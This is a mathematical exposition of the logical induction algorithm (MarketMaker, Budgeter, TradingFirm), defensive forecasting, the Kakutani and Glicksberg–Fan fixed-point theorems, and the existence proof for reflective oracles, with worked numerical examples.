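The fixed point may be irrational, so a machine can't always output it exactly. For example, if a trader orders 1 − 2V² shares at price V, the only fixed point is 1/√2, about 0.7071. MarketMaker, the subroutine that sets the prices, instead searches on day n for rational prices at which the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. It lists all candidate valuations and tests them one by one until one passes.

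On day 5, MarketMaker needs a price at which the trader can gain at most 1/32, or about 0.031. Suppose the trader's order is for 1 − 2V² shares at price V, and MarketMaker tries fractions in order of their denominators. At 1/2, the trader buys half a share and could gain up to 0.25. At 2/3, it buys 1/9 of a share and could gain up to 1/27, or about 0.037, which is still over the limit. At 5/7, it sells 1/49 of a share and could gain up to about 0.015, so the search stops. On day 7, the limit is 1/128, or about 0.008, so the same order rules out 5/7. The search continues to 7/10, where the trader could gain up to 0.006.

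The search always ends. For a fixed world, the trader's gain is a continuous function of the prices. Only the truth values of the k sentences in the strategy matter, so there are at most 2ᵏ cases, and the largest gain among them is also continuous. At the fixed point this largest gain is at most 0, so it stays below 2⁻ⁿ in some region around that point. This region contains rational prices, and the list reaches one of them after finitely many steps.

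Each test is also finite and exact. Rational prices put into a trader's formulas produce rational orders, which a machine can compare with 2⁻ⁿ without rounding. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) shows why exactness matters in a related setting, where a trader commits to a position and a program then moves the price against it. If the trader holds one share at 100, the price falls to 90, and if the trader then bets on a further fall, the price rises to 99. This needs no fixed point, because the position is settled before the price moves. But the program must determine whether the position is positive, negative or zero. If the trader supplies only better and better approximations to its position, the program may run forever when the position is exactly zero.

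The search is simple but slow. A grid with a spacing of 0.1 has 11 points for one sentence and about 7 × 10²⁰ for twenty, and steep strategies need far finer grids. Garrabrant and colleagues give no running time for their algorithm, because the running time depends on the order in which the search lists its candidates. That order also determines which prices the market uses when several would pass. Against the trader that pushes V(φ) + V(¬φ) toward 1, a search that tries (0, 0) and then (0, 1) stops at (0, 1) and gives φ a price of 0, although there is no evidence against φ.

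If MarketMaker faces the same trader every day, the trader's total gain in any world is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds $1. The trader therefore can't exploit the market, though it may lose any amount.

### Combining all traders into one

The criterion requires that no efficient trader can exploit the market, but MarketMaker protects against only one trader. The rest of the construction builds a single trader that exploits the market whenever any efficient trader does.

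A logical inductor starts with a list of all efficient traders. No algorithm can decide in general whether a given program runs in polynomial time, so the list has one trader for each pair of a Turing machine M and a polynomial f. On day n, that trader runs M for at most f(n) steps. If M produces a valid strategy in that time, the trader uses it, and otherwise it makes no trades. The time limit makes every trader on the list efficient, and the list includes every efficient trader.

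Simply adding up their orders would not work. If one trader gains a dollar every day and another loses a dollar every day, their sum gains nothing, and the gains of the one disappear in the losses of the other. The subroutine Budgeter prevents this by capping each trader's losses at a budget of b dollars. If a trader has already lost its whole budget in some world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter cancels all its further orders. Otherwise it multiplies the day's orders by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

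1 / max(1, loss today / money available),

where the money available is b plus the trader's net worth before today. IssaRice gives an example with $10 available, where the day's orders would lose $30 in one world and $50 in another. Budgeter multiplies them by 10/50, so the losses become $6 and $10. If no plausible world has the trader overspending, the factor is 1 and the orders go through unchanged. The formula uses only permitted operations, so the reduced orders are still continuous in the prices.

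Budgeter is also the step that uses the list of established sentences. MarketMaker doesn't need the list, because it guards against losses in every world. Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 buys one share of φ at 40 cents. Until φ is settled, the trader has only 60 cents to spend, which is what it would have left in the worst plausible world. Once φ is on the list, worlds where φ is false are no longer plausible, and the trader has $1.60. It can then place larger orders, which move prices further. A trader that bet against φ has less to spend, or nothing at all.

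For each trader k on the list and each whole-number budget b, the subroutine TradingFirm applies Budgeter and multiplies the resulting orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. It then adds up the results. Trader k joins only on day k, so there are finitely many traders on any day. There are infinitely many budgets, but a large enough budget never restricts a trader's orders. The terms for larger budgets therefore differ only in their weights, which form a geometric series with a known sum. This makes TradingFirm's output an ordinary trading strategy that a machine can write down in full.

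The firm as a whole can't lose more than $2, which is the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all k and b. Suppose some efficient trader exploited the market. Its losses would have a limit, so with a large enough budget b, Budgeter would not change its trades, and its gains would have no upper limit. The firm's net worth would be at least 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ times the trader's, minus $2, so it would have no upper limit either, and the firm would also exploit the market.

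Each day, the logical induction algorithm runs TradingFirm to compute a strategy from the past prices, then runs MarketMaker to find prices for that strategy. MarketMaker keeps the firm's total gain to at most $1, so the firm doesn't exploit the market, and hence no efficient trader does.

The same inequality limits what each trader can win. Since the firm never gains more than $1, trader k with budget b can never gain more than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For k = 3 and b = 2, the limit is $96. For the fiftieth trader with the same budget, it is about 13.5 quadrillion dollars. The guarantee holds for every efficient trader, but it is very weak for traders far down the list.

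The construction uses Brouwer's theorem only once, to show that MarketMaker's search ends. The algorithm never computes a fixed point. The list of traders, the budgets, the weights and the final contradiction need only arithmetic and geometric series. Everything Garrabrant and colleagues prove about logical inductors in general, such as that their prices converge, follows from the criterion, so it holds for any prices that satisfy it, whatever method produced them.

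### Defensive forecasting

Before logical induction, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer's *Defensive forecasting* (2005) introduced the idea of choosing a forecast so that a known betting strategy can't profit from it. Garrabrant and colleagues do not cite this paper. In its game, a player called Skeptic announces a continuous function S that gives the size of a bet for each possible forecast. Forecaster then announces a probability p, and Reality reveals an outcome y, which is 0 or 1. Skeptic gains S(p) × (y − p). Forecaster can always prevent a gain. If S is 0 somewhere, Forecaster picks such a point. If S is never 0, then by the intermediate value theorem it is either positive everywhere, in which case Forecaster announces 1, or negative everywhere, in which case Forecaster announces 0. This result is the Fixed Point Lemma for a single sentence.

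*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the result to outcomes with many, even infinitely many, coordinates. Its central step is to find a forecast f such that the product of Skeptic's bet with y − f is at most 0 for every outcome y. This is the lemma's inequality with forecasts in place of prices and outcomes in place of worlds. Vovk's *Predictions as statements and decisions* (2006) relates the method to a lemma of Leonid Levin, which yields forecasts that are ideal by any one chosen test of randomness.

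Most of what logical induction adds to the forecasting games is accounting. In those games Reality reveals the outcome every round, so Skeptic's capital is always known. A logical sentence may not be proved for years, or ever, so logical induction needs plausible worlds and the elaborate caps in Budgeter. It also needs prices that a machine can write down exactly, which is why the trader can gain up to 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n.

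The discontinuous trader has no fixed point, but if the market may set its price at random after seeing the strategy, it can still keep the trader's average gain small. Suppose the price is 0.49 or 0.50 with equal probability. The trader buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.50, so it gains half a cent on average whether φ is true or false. Vovk (2007), in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, derives such randomised forecasts from continuous ones by smoothing the bets. Replacing the trader's order at each price by its average over all prices within 0.01 gives the continuous order with the factor 100. That order has a fixed point at 1/2, and drawing the price at random from the interval between 0.49 and 0.51 again limits the trader's average gain to half a cent. Vovk also shows that if there are finitely many possible outcomes, the randomised forecast needs no more values than there are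 outcomes, so two are enough for a yes-or-no question.

Dean Foster and Sergiu Hart make the same division in their work on calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives probability p happen about a fraction p of the time. In *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2021), they base their methods on two theorems, which they restate in *Calibeating* (2022). One yields a single forecast and is equivalent to Brouwer's theorem. The other yields a probability distribution over forecasts and is equivalent to John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the basic result on two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A logical inductor's prices are forecasts of the first kind, since the algorithm is deterministic and the traders' strategies are continuous.

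An argument in *Calibeating* carries over to show that the Fixed Point Lemma, if stated for all continuous orders, is as strong as Brouwer's theorem for cubes. Let g be any continuous map from the cube to itself, and imagine a trader whose orders at the prices V are g(V) − V. By the lemma there are prices V at which this trader gains nothing in any world. Worlds correspond to the corners of the cube, and every point of the cube is a weighted average of corners, so the inequality holds with any point in place of W. Putting in g(V) itself gives

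Σ (g(V)(φ) − V(φ))² ≤ 0.

A sum of squares can't be negative, so every term is 0 and g(V) = V. A proof of the lemma for all continuous strategies must therefore use Brouwer's theorem or something equally strong.

Defensive forecasting has attracted new interest since 2025. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) gives an elementary introduction to the techniques, which it calls underappreciated, and derives simple, near-optimal algorithms for calibration, for combining expert advice, and for conformal prediction, which attaches error margins to forecasts as data arrive. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (2026) cites both this introduction and the original papers. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) instead groups logical induction with learning systems that work as markets, including the boundedly rational inductive agent, which hands each decision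 to the highest-bidding trader. The paper interprets the main results on logical inductors and these agents as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that market prices leave no easy profits.

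## Kakutani's theorem for set-valued maps

The earlier function that jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 1/2 has no fixed point, because its graph never touches the diagonal y = x. Allowing every value from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 turns it into a set-valued map F, with F(x) = {1} for x below 1/2, F(1/2) = [0, 1], and F(x) = {0} for x above 1/2. Since 1/2 belongs to F(1/2), it is a fixed point. On the graph, the added values form a vertical segment that joins the two steps and crosses the diagonal at (1/2, 1/2).

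Kakutani (1941), in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem*, gave general conditions under which a set-valued map has a fixed point. Let S be a nonempty compact convex set in finite-dimensional space, and let F send each point x of S to a set F(x) of points of S. Then some x belongs to F(x), provided that:

- F(x) is nonempty and convex for every x.
- F has a closed graph. If points xₙ approach x, points yₙ approach y, and each yₙ belongs to F(xₙ), then y belongs to F(x).

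If every F(x) is a single point, a closed graph amounts to continuity, and the theorem reduces to Brouwer's.

The original step function has convex values, because a single point is a convex set, but its graph is not closed. The points (0.4, 1), (0.49, 1), (0.499, 1), … lie on the graph and approach (1/2, 1), which is not on the graph. Adding the value 1 at 1/2 closes the graph, but then F(1/2) is {0, 1}, which is not convex, and there is still no fixed point. Convexity also requires every number between 0 and 1, so the two conditions together force F(1/2) = [0, 1].

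Oyama's lecture slides *From Imitation Games to Kakutani* (2016), on a paper by Andrew McLennan and Rabee Tourky, give a recipe for filling in other maps. The new F(x) consists of the points that, for every δ > 0, belong to the smallest closed convex set containing the map's values at all points within δ of x. For the step function at 1/2, the values 0 and 1 both occur within any δ, so the recipe gives [0, 1]. At 0.6, only the value 0 occurs when δ is below 0.1, so the recipe gives {0}. The fixed point of the filled-in map is not a fixed point of the original function, so filling in helps only where any value at the jump is acceptable.

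Kakutani called a map with a closed graph "upper semi-continuous". Many authors now use this term for a map F where every open set that contains F(x) also contains F(x′) for all x′ close enough to x. Cobzaş (2006) proves in *Fixed Point Theorems in Locally Convex Spaces* that the two definitions agree if the values are closed sets in a compact space. They can differ if the values are unbounded. For example, the map that sends 0 to 0 and every positive x to 1/x has a closed graph, because 1/x grows without limit as x approaches 0 and so never approaches a point outside the graph. But the map is not continuous at 0, so it does not meet the second definition.

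### The proof from Brouwer's theorem

Kakutani's proof replaces the set-valued map with continuous functions that follow it more and more closely. For the filled-in step function, mark grid points on the interval, choose one allowed value at each, and join the chosen values by straight lines. At 1/2 any value from 0 to 1 will do, so choose 0. The result is a continuous function with a ramp in place of the jump, and by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point:

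| Grid step | Where the ramp falls from 1 to 0 | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.45455 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.49505 |
| 0.001 | 0.499 to 0.500 | 0.49950 |

Each fixed point is a weighted average of the values at the two ends of the ramp. With a grid step of 0.1, for instance, the value 1 has weight 0.45455 and the value 0 has the rest. As the grid gets finer, the fixed points, both ends of the ramp and both weights all approach 1/2. Because the graph of F is closed, F(1/2) contains both 0 and 1. Because F(1/2) is convex, it also contains their average, 1/2, so 1/2 is a fixed point of F.

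The proof for a triangle follows the same steps. Cut the triangle into small triangles, choose an allowed value at each corner, and extend these choices linearly over each small triangle. By Brouwer's theorem, the resulting continuous function has a fixed point p. If a, b and c are the corners of a small triangle that contains p, and a′, b′ and c′ are the values chosen there, then

p = λa′ + μb′ + νc′,

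where the weights λ, μ and ν are not negative and add up to 1.

We repeat this with finer and finer subdivisions. By compactness, p, the three chosen values and the three weights all converge along some subsequence. Let x be the limit of p. The small triangles shrink, so their corners also converge to x. Each chosen value belongs to F at its corner, so by the closed graph the limits of a′, b′ and c′ all belong to F(x). The equation above still holds in the limit, so x is a weighted average of these three limits. Since F(x) is convex, x belongs to F(x).

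The argument is the same in higher dimensions, except that there are more corners. Kakutani extends the result to any compact convex set in the same way as in the earlier proof of Brouwer's theorem.

Oyama's slides also contain a proof that doesn't use Brouwer's theorem. It builds a sequence of points and picks an allowed value at each. Each new point is a weighted average of the values picked so far, with positive weight only on values picked at the earlier points nearest to it. Suitable weights exist because they correspond to an equilibrium of a two-player game where one player tries only to imitate the other, and the Lemke–Howson algorithm finds such an equilibrium in finitely many steps.

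If the procedure starts at 0, the step function's value there is 1. That is the only value so far, so the next point is 1, where the value is 0. The third point must be an average of 1 and 0, and only equal weights satisfy the rule. They give 1/2, which is equally near to 0 and 1. In general the procedure doesn't reach a fixed point so quickly, but by compactness some subsequence of the points converges. The values averaged along it come from points closer and closer to the limit, and the closed graph and convexity again make the limit a fixed point.

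Kakutani used his theorem to simplify von Neumann's 1937 proof that certain closed sets U and V in a product K × L intersect, where K and L are compact and convex. For each x in K, the points y in L with (x, y) in U must form a nonempty convex set Uₓ. For each y in L, the points x in K with (x, y) in V must form a nonempty convex set V_y. If K and L are intervals, U is a band that crosses the rectangle K × L from left to right, and V is a band that crosses it from bottom to top. By Kakutani's theorem, the map that sends (x, y) to the set V_y × Uₓ has a fixed point, which lies in both U and V. The minimax theorem for two-player games follows from this result. In 1950, John Nash used Kakutani's theorem to prove that games with any finite number of players have equilibria. Cobzaş notes that Kakutani's theorem can also be derived from von Neumann's by taking the graph of F as one set and the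 diagonal as the other.

### Infinitely many questions at once

A logical inductor prices only finitely many sentences a day, but a reflective oracle has an answer probability for every pair of a machine and a rational number p. Machines and rational numbers both have finite descriptions, so all the pairs fit in one infinite list. An oracle is then a point (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) with every coordinate between 0 and 1.

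Dealing with the questions a few at a time doesn't work in general. Fallenstein and colleagues show that the existence of Nash equilibria is enough for a finite set of questions if the machines involved ask a limited number of questions, all from that set. But suppose the first machine asks about the second, the second about the third, and so on forever. Any finite set that contains one of these questions includes a question about a machine whose own question is outside the set.

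To apply a fixed-point theorem to all the coordinates together, we must define convergence for sequences of such points. In the product topology, a sequence converges if each coordinate converges, even if some coordinates take much longer than others. For example, let eₙ be the point with 1 in place n and 0 everywhere else. Each coordinate is 1 for only one value of n, so the sequence e₁, e₂, e₃, … converges to the point whose coordinates are all 0.

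A single distance describes this kind of convergence:

d(x, y) = |x₁ − y₁|/2 + |x₂ − y₂|/4 + |x₃ − y₃|/8 + …

If two points differ by at most 0.001 in each of the first ten coordinates, their distance is less than 0.002, because the remaining coordinates together contribute at most 1/1024. Since later coordinates contribute so little, points that converge in each coordinate also converge in this distance, and the converse holds too. The infinite cube is therefore metrizable, so we can use sequences to check that a set is compact or a graph is closed.

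The cube is also compact. Any sequence of points in it has a subsequence along which the first coordinate converges, because the coordinates lie in [0, 1]. That subsequence has a further subsequence along which the second coordinate also converges, and so on. Take the first point of the first subsequence, the second point of the second, and so on. From its kth point on, this new sequence is a subsequence of the kth one, so its kth coordinate converges, for every k.

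Andrey Tychonoff proved that any product of compact spaces is compact, even with uncountably many factors. But a sequence in such a product may have no convergent subsequence. For example, suppose there is one coordinate for every infinite string s of 0s and 1s, and the nth point's coordinate at s is the nth digit of s. For any subsequence, some string s has digits that alternate between 0 and 1 along it, so the coordinate at s does not converge. Proofs for general spaces therefore replace sequences with nets, which can have index sets other than the whole numbers.

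The earlier example of a continuous map with no fixed point, on an infinite-dimensional ball, used the distance given by the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Any two of the points eₙ are √2 apart, so no subsequence converges and the ball is not compact. In the product topology, where convergence means convergence in each coordinate, the ball is compact but the map is no longer continuous. The points eₙ converge to 0, and so do their images eₙ₊₁, but the map sends 0 to (1, 0, 0, …). This topology makes compactness easier to obtain at the expense of continuity. Continuity is still easy to check if each coordinate of the output depends continuously on only finitely many coordinates of the input, and the map used for reflective oracles has conditions of this kind.

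### The versions of Fan and Glicksberg

Ky Fan and Glicksberg each extended Kakutani's theorem to infinite dimensions in 1952, Glicksberg in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*. Delatte (2022), in *Lecture 1. The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Ky Fan fixed point theorem*, states the result with the same two conditions as the 1941 theorem. A set-valued map from a nonempty compact convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff space to itself has a fixed point if its values are nonempty and convex and its graph is closed. A locally convex Hausdorff space is a vector space with continuous addition and scaling in which limits are unique and every neighbourhood of a point contains a convex neighbourhood of that point. One example is the space of all infinite sequences of real numbers with the product topology, where a basic neighbourhood is convex because it restricts finitely many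 coordinates to intervals and leaves the others free.

The result for the infinite cube follows from Kakutani's theorem. Let F be a map that meets the conditions. For each n, the points whose coordinates after the nth are all 0 form an n-dimensional cube. Applying F to a point of this cube and replacing every coordinate after the nth with 0 in each allowed value gives a set-valued map from the cube to itself. This map meets Kakutani's conditions, so it has a fixed point pₙ, which means that F(pₙ) contains a point qₙ with the same first n coordinates as pₙ. Some subsequence of the pₙ converges to a point p. The corresponding qₙ also converge to p, because pₙ and qₙ agree in any given coordinate once n is large enough. Since the graph of F is closed, p belongs to F(p).

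The map that sends (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) to (1 − x₂, 1 − x₃, 1 − x₄, …) shows why the subsequence is necessary. Each coordinate depends on the next, as in the endless chain of machines. With three coordinates and zeros after them, the only fixed point of the shortened map is (1, 0, 1). With four, it is (0, 1, 0, 1). The first coordinate flips each time n grows by one, so the sequence of these fixed points doesn't converge. Those for odd n converge to (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and those for even n to (0, 1, 0, 1, …). Both limits are fixed points of the full map, and so is (t, 1 − t, t, 1 − t, …) for every t between 0 and 1.

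Glicksberg's proof for general spaces also reduces the problem to finitely many dimensions. Given a convex neighbourhood V of 0, compactness gives finitely many points of the set such that every point of the set differs from one of them by an element of V. The smallest convex set containing these points is finite-dimensional. Adding V to each F(x) makes it overlap this finite-dimensional set, so Kakutani's theorem applies there. Shrinking V then leads to a fixed point of F.

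*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) uses the theorem for a market whose prices are forecasts of an infinite sequence of observations. An incomplete model describes only some features of the sequence. For example, it might require every second observation to copy the one before it and place no restriction on the others. Countably many gamblers bet on the future, and the prices must be set so that the gamblers together make no net profit. Each forecast covers the whole infinite future, so even one day's prices have infinitely many coordinates, and Brouwer's theorem is not enough. More than one forecast may satisfy the no-profit condition, so Kosoy also uses a selection theorem to make the chosen forecast a measurable function of past observations.

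### Traders with set-valued strategies

Set-valued maps can also handle the discontinuous trader that buys one share of φ when the price is below 1/2 and sells one otherwise. Suppose that at a price of exactly 1/2 the trader accepts any order between selling one share and buying one. Its price-adjustment map is then the filled-in step function. At the map's fixed point, the price is 1/2 and the trader orders nothing.

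Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, has sketched a market that permits such strategies. Every good has a price between $0 and $1, and all trades go through a market maker who can predict how the traders will respond to any prices that day. Kakutani's theorem shows that there are prices at which the market maker takes no risk. In Demski's example, one trader wants to invest 70 cents in a good and another wants to bet 30 cents against it. A seller must hold $1 for every share sold, and the sale price counts towards this. At a price of 50 cents, the first trader would buy 1.4 shares and the second would sell only 0.6. At 70 cents, each trades exactly one share, so the market maker can collect from one trader whatever it later owes the other.

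A trader in this market can follow the rule "buy below 3 cents, sell above 3 cents" exactly, as long as it accepts whatever order the market maker chooses at 3 cents. A continuous strategy can only approximate this rule with a steep ramp. The market maker has to choose an order as well as a price, because the price alone no longer determines how much the trader buys.

With several sentences, the price-adjustment map needs a change. Suppose that two prices are both 1/2 and that the trader accepts any order on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 2). Adding these orders to the prices and cutting off at 1 gives a path from (1/2, 1/2) to (3/4, 1) and then along the edge to (1, 1). This path bends, so it is not convex and Kakutani's theorem does not apply. One remedy is a map that sends each pair (V, T) of prices and orders to every pair (V′, T′) such that the trader accepts T′ at the prices V, and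 V′ maximizes the cost of T. If the orders stay within fixed limits, this map meets Kakutani's conditions. At a fixed point, everything the trader buys costs $1 and everything it sells goes for $0, as in the proof of the Fixed Point Lemma.

*Counterfactual induction algorithm sketch fixpoint proof*, a post on the Alignment Forum, also uses a set-valued map for a market, but its sets contain lists of prices. The map sends each price list to the set of all price lists that satisfy certain axioms and make the traders' combined bet at the original prices unwinnable.

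Kakutani's theorem restores the fixed point for a discontinuous trader, but MarketMaker's search for rational prices may still fail. Suppose a trader buys one share when 2V² is less than 1, sells one when it is greater, and accepts any trade in between when the two are equal. The only fixed point is the irrational price 1/√2. At any lower rational price, the trader buys a share and gains more than 29 cents if φ is true, and at any higher one, it sells a share and gains more than 70 cents if φ is false. From day 2 on, no rational price keeps the possible gain below 2⁻ⁿ dollars, so the search would never end. The earlier proof that it ends does not apply here, because it assumes that the trader's strategy is continuous. Demski does not define a computable version of the market. As with the trader that switches at 1/2, choosing randomly between two nearby rational prices, one on each side of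 1/√2, would keep the average gain small.

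## Reflective oracles: the existence proof

The proof that reflective oracles exist uses the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. Most of the work in the proof is finding a set-valued map that meets the theorem's conditions and whose fixed points are reflective oracles.

### The two reflection conditions

The machines in question are the coin-flipping oracle machines introduced earlier. A query to their oracle O is a pair (M, p), where M is the code of such a machine and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It asks, roughly, whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and the oracle answers 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no". Suppose for now that M halts with probability 1 and always outputs 0 or 1. Fallenstein and colleagues call O reflective if it meets two conditions for every such query:

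- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O answers 1 with probability 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O answers 0 with probability 1.

The phrase "M outputs 1" makes the conditions circular, because M runs with access to O. If M outputs 1 with probability exactly p, neither condition applies, and O may answer 1 with any probability.

Separate calls to the oracle O are independent, even when they repeat the same query. Suppose O answers 1 to some query with probability x. A machine that makes this query twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 1 will output 1 with probability x². If O had to repeat its first answer, the probability would be x. Because the calls are independent, a table with one answer probability for each query describes the oracle completely, so an oracle is a point in the infinite cube.

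### Why the oracle answers threshold questions

No oracle could report the exact probability that a machine outputs 1, because the earlier program whose output jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 1/2 would make every report about itself wrong. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) describes a simpler failure. Suppose an oracle returns whatever bit a program returns, and may return either bit if the program loops forever. A program that queries the oracle about its own output and then returns the opposite bit makes the oracle wrong.

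A machine can approximate the probability to any precision by asking threshold questions. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.3. At the thresholds 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16 and 9/32, the answers are 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the probability lies between 9/32 and 5/16, or about 0.281 and 0.313. Each further question halves the interval.

If the search tests the exact probability, the answer may be random, but the search still converges to the right number. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 1/2. If the first answer is 1, the search continues between 1/2 and 1, where every later answer is 0, so it approaches 1/2 from above. If the first answer is 0, the search approaches 1/2 from below. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that this randomness prevents a machine from determining the probability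 exactly and so blocks the diagonal argument. A machine can't follow the rule "output 1 if my own probability is below 1/2", because no finite number of answers separates 1/2 from every number just below it.

Another possible design is an oracle that answers 1 about M with exactly the probability that M outputs 1, as if it had run M once. Because its definition involves no jumps, Brouwer's theorem extended to infinitely many coordinates is enough to prove that it exists. But it is much less useful than a reflective oracle. If M outputs 1 with probability 0.501, this oracle answers 0 almost half the time, while a reflective oracle always answers 1 to (M, 1/2). An agent that wants to know which of two actions is better needs the reliable answer. The reflective oracle is reliable because its answer jumps at the threshold, and this jump is why its existence proof uses set-valued maps.

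### Machines that ask about themselves

Kleene's recursion theorem lets a machine use its own code, much as the diagonal lemma lets a sentence refer to itself. In each example below, the machine M asks the oracle a question about M, and x is the probability that the oracle answers 1.

The liar machine M queries the oracle on (M, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, this probability would be above 1/2, and the oracle would always have to answer 1, so x would be 1. If x were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer 0, so x would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so x = 1/2. M then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and neither reflection condition applies. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that every reflective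 oracle must answer this query with a fair coin.

If the threshold is 0.7 instead, the machine still outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x is below 0.3, the output probability is above 0.7, so x must be 1. If x is above 0.3, the output probability is below 0.7, so x must be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so x = 0.3. The oracle therefore answers "yes" 30% of the time, and the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.7, exactly at the threshold. At every other threshold, the oracle's answer about this machine is certain. For example, it always answers "yes" at 0.6 and "no" at 0.8.

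Suppose a machine M repeats the oracle's answer to (M, 1/2), and let x be the probability that M outputs 1. If x is above 1/2, the oracle must answer 1, so x = 1. If x is below 1/2, the oracle must answer 0, so x = 0. The reflection conditions allow both of these values as well as x = 1/2, and don't favour any of the three.

The answer probability can also be irrational. Suppose M asks (M, 1/2) twice and outputs 0 if both answers are 1, and 1 otherwise. It outputs 1 with probability 1 − x². By the same reasoning as for the liar machine, this probability must equal 1/2, so x is 1/√2, or about 0.707.

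In all four cases, x is a fixed point of a set-valued map. The map sends x to {1} if the output probability is above the threshold, to {0} if it is below, and to the interval [0, 1] if it equals the threshold. For the liar machine, the map is the filled-in step function from the previous section, whose graph crosses the diagonal once. For the repeating machine, the step goes up instead of down, and the graph meets the diagonal three times.

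### A table of answers and a table of outputs

A natural first attempt to handle all machines at once uses a map that depends on output probabilities that can jump. The map takes a table of answer probabilities, finds the probability that each machine outputs 1 when run with that table, and corrects the answers accordingly. Suppose that a machine repeats the same query until the answer is 1, and then outputs 1. If the answer is 1 with any positive probability, even 0.001, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1. If the answer probability is 0, the machine runs forever, so its probability of outputting 1 drops to 0.

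Fallenstein and colleagues avoid this difficulty in Appendix B of their paper by treating the output probabilities as unknowns too. A point of their space is a pair of tables:

- query(M, p) is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (M, p).
- eval(M) is a number from 0 to 1 that stands for the probability that M outputs 1.

At an arbitrary point of the space, the numbers in eval may be unrelated to the machines' behavior. They become meaningful only at a fixed point. There are countably many machines and queries, so the pairs form an infinite-dimensional cube, which is convex and, in the product topology, compact.

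The proof also counts the contents of a machine's tapes as part of the machine, so running a machine for one step gives another machine on the list. The proof can therefore describe each machine by its next step alone, without running it to the end.

The set-valued map f sends a pair (query, eval) to the set of all pairs (query′, eval′) that meet certain conditions. For the new answers, the condition compares the old eval with the threshold:

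- If eval(M) > p, then query′(M, p) = 1.
- If eval(M) < p, then query′(M, p) = 0.
- If eval(M) = p, then query′(M, p) can be any number from 0 to 1.

For the new outputs, the condition depends on what M does in its next step:

- **A deterministic step** turns M into a machine N. Then eval′(M) = eval(N).
- **A coin flip** turns M into N with probability r and into N′ otherwise. Then eval′(M) = r × eval(N) + (1 − r) × eval(N′).
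- **A halt** with output 1 gives eval′(M) = 1, and a halt with output 0 gives eval′(M) = 0. If M halts with any other output, eval′(M) can be any number from 0 to 1.
- **An oracle call** on (K, p) turns M into N if the answer is 0 and into N′ if it is 1. With q = query(K, p), the condition is eval′(M) = (1 − q) × eval(N) + q × eval(N′).

For the liar machine L, these rules involve very few numbers. After the answer 0 it halts with output 1, and after the answer 1 it halts with output 0. Once eval has the right values for these two halting machines, the rule for the oracle call becomes eval′(L) = 1 − query(L, 1/2). Starting with both numbers at 0 and applying the map repeatedly gives:

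| Applications of f | query(L, 1/2) | eval(L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth application returns to the start, so the sequence never converges. At the fixed point, both numbers are 1/2. There the rule for query′ allows every value from 0 to 1, including 1/2, and the rule for eval′ gives 1 − 1/2 = 1/2.

### Checking the conditions of the theorem

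The set f(query, eval) is never empty. The rules for query′ can't conflict, because eval(M) can't be both above and below p. The rules for eval′ always give 0, 1, an old value or a weighted average of two old values, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

The set is also convex. Once the old pair is fixed, each entry of the new pair has either a single permitted value or the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the choice for one entry doesn't restrict the others. So if two new pairs are permitted, every pair on the segment between them is too. The set is closed because each entry's permitted values form a closed set.

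To prove that the graph is closed, suppose that the old pairs (queryₙ, evalₙ) converge to (query, eval), that the new pairs (query′ₙ, eval′ₙ) converge to (query′, eval′), and that each new pair is permitted for the corresponding old pair. We must show that (query′, eval′) is permitted for (query, eval). Checking sequences is enough because the space is metrizable, a detail that the original proof omits and Wyeth and colleagues supply.

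The rules for eval′ survive the limit because they are equations between sums and products of at most four old numbers. For example, a machine that makes an oracle call satisfies

eval′ₙ(M) = (1 − qₙ) × evalₙ(N) + qₙ × evalₙ(N′)

for every n. Each number on the right converges, so the equation also holds for the limits. This is where it helps to describe machines one step at a time. An equation for the result of the whole run could involve infinitely many oracle calls, and it might fail in the limit.

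For query′, suppose eval(M) > p. Since evalₙ(M) converges to eval(M), evalₙ(M) > p for all large enough n. For those n, query′ₙ(M, p) = 1, so the limit query′(M, p) is 1, as the rule requires. The case eval(M) < p is symmetrical. If eval(M) = p, the rule permits any limit.

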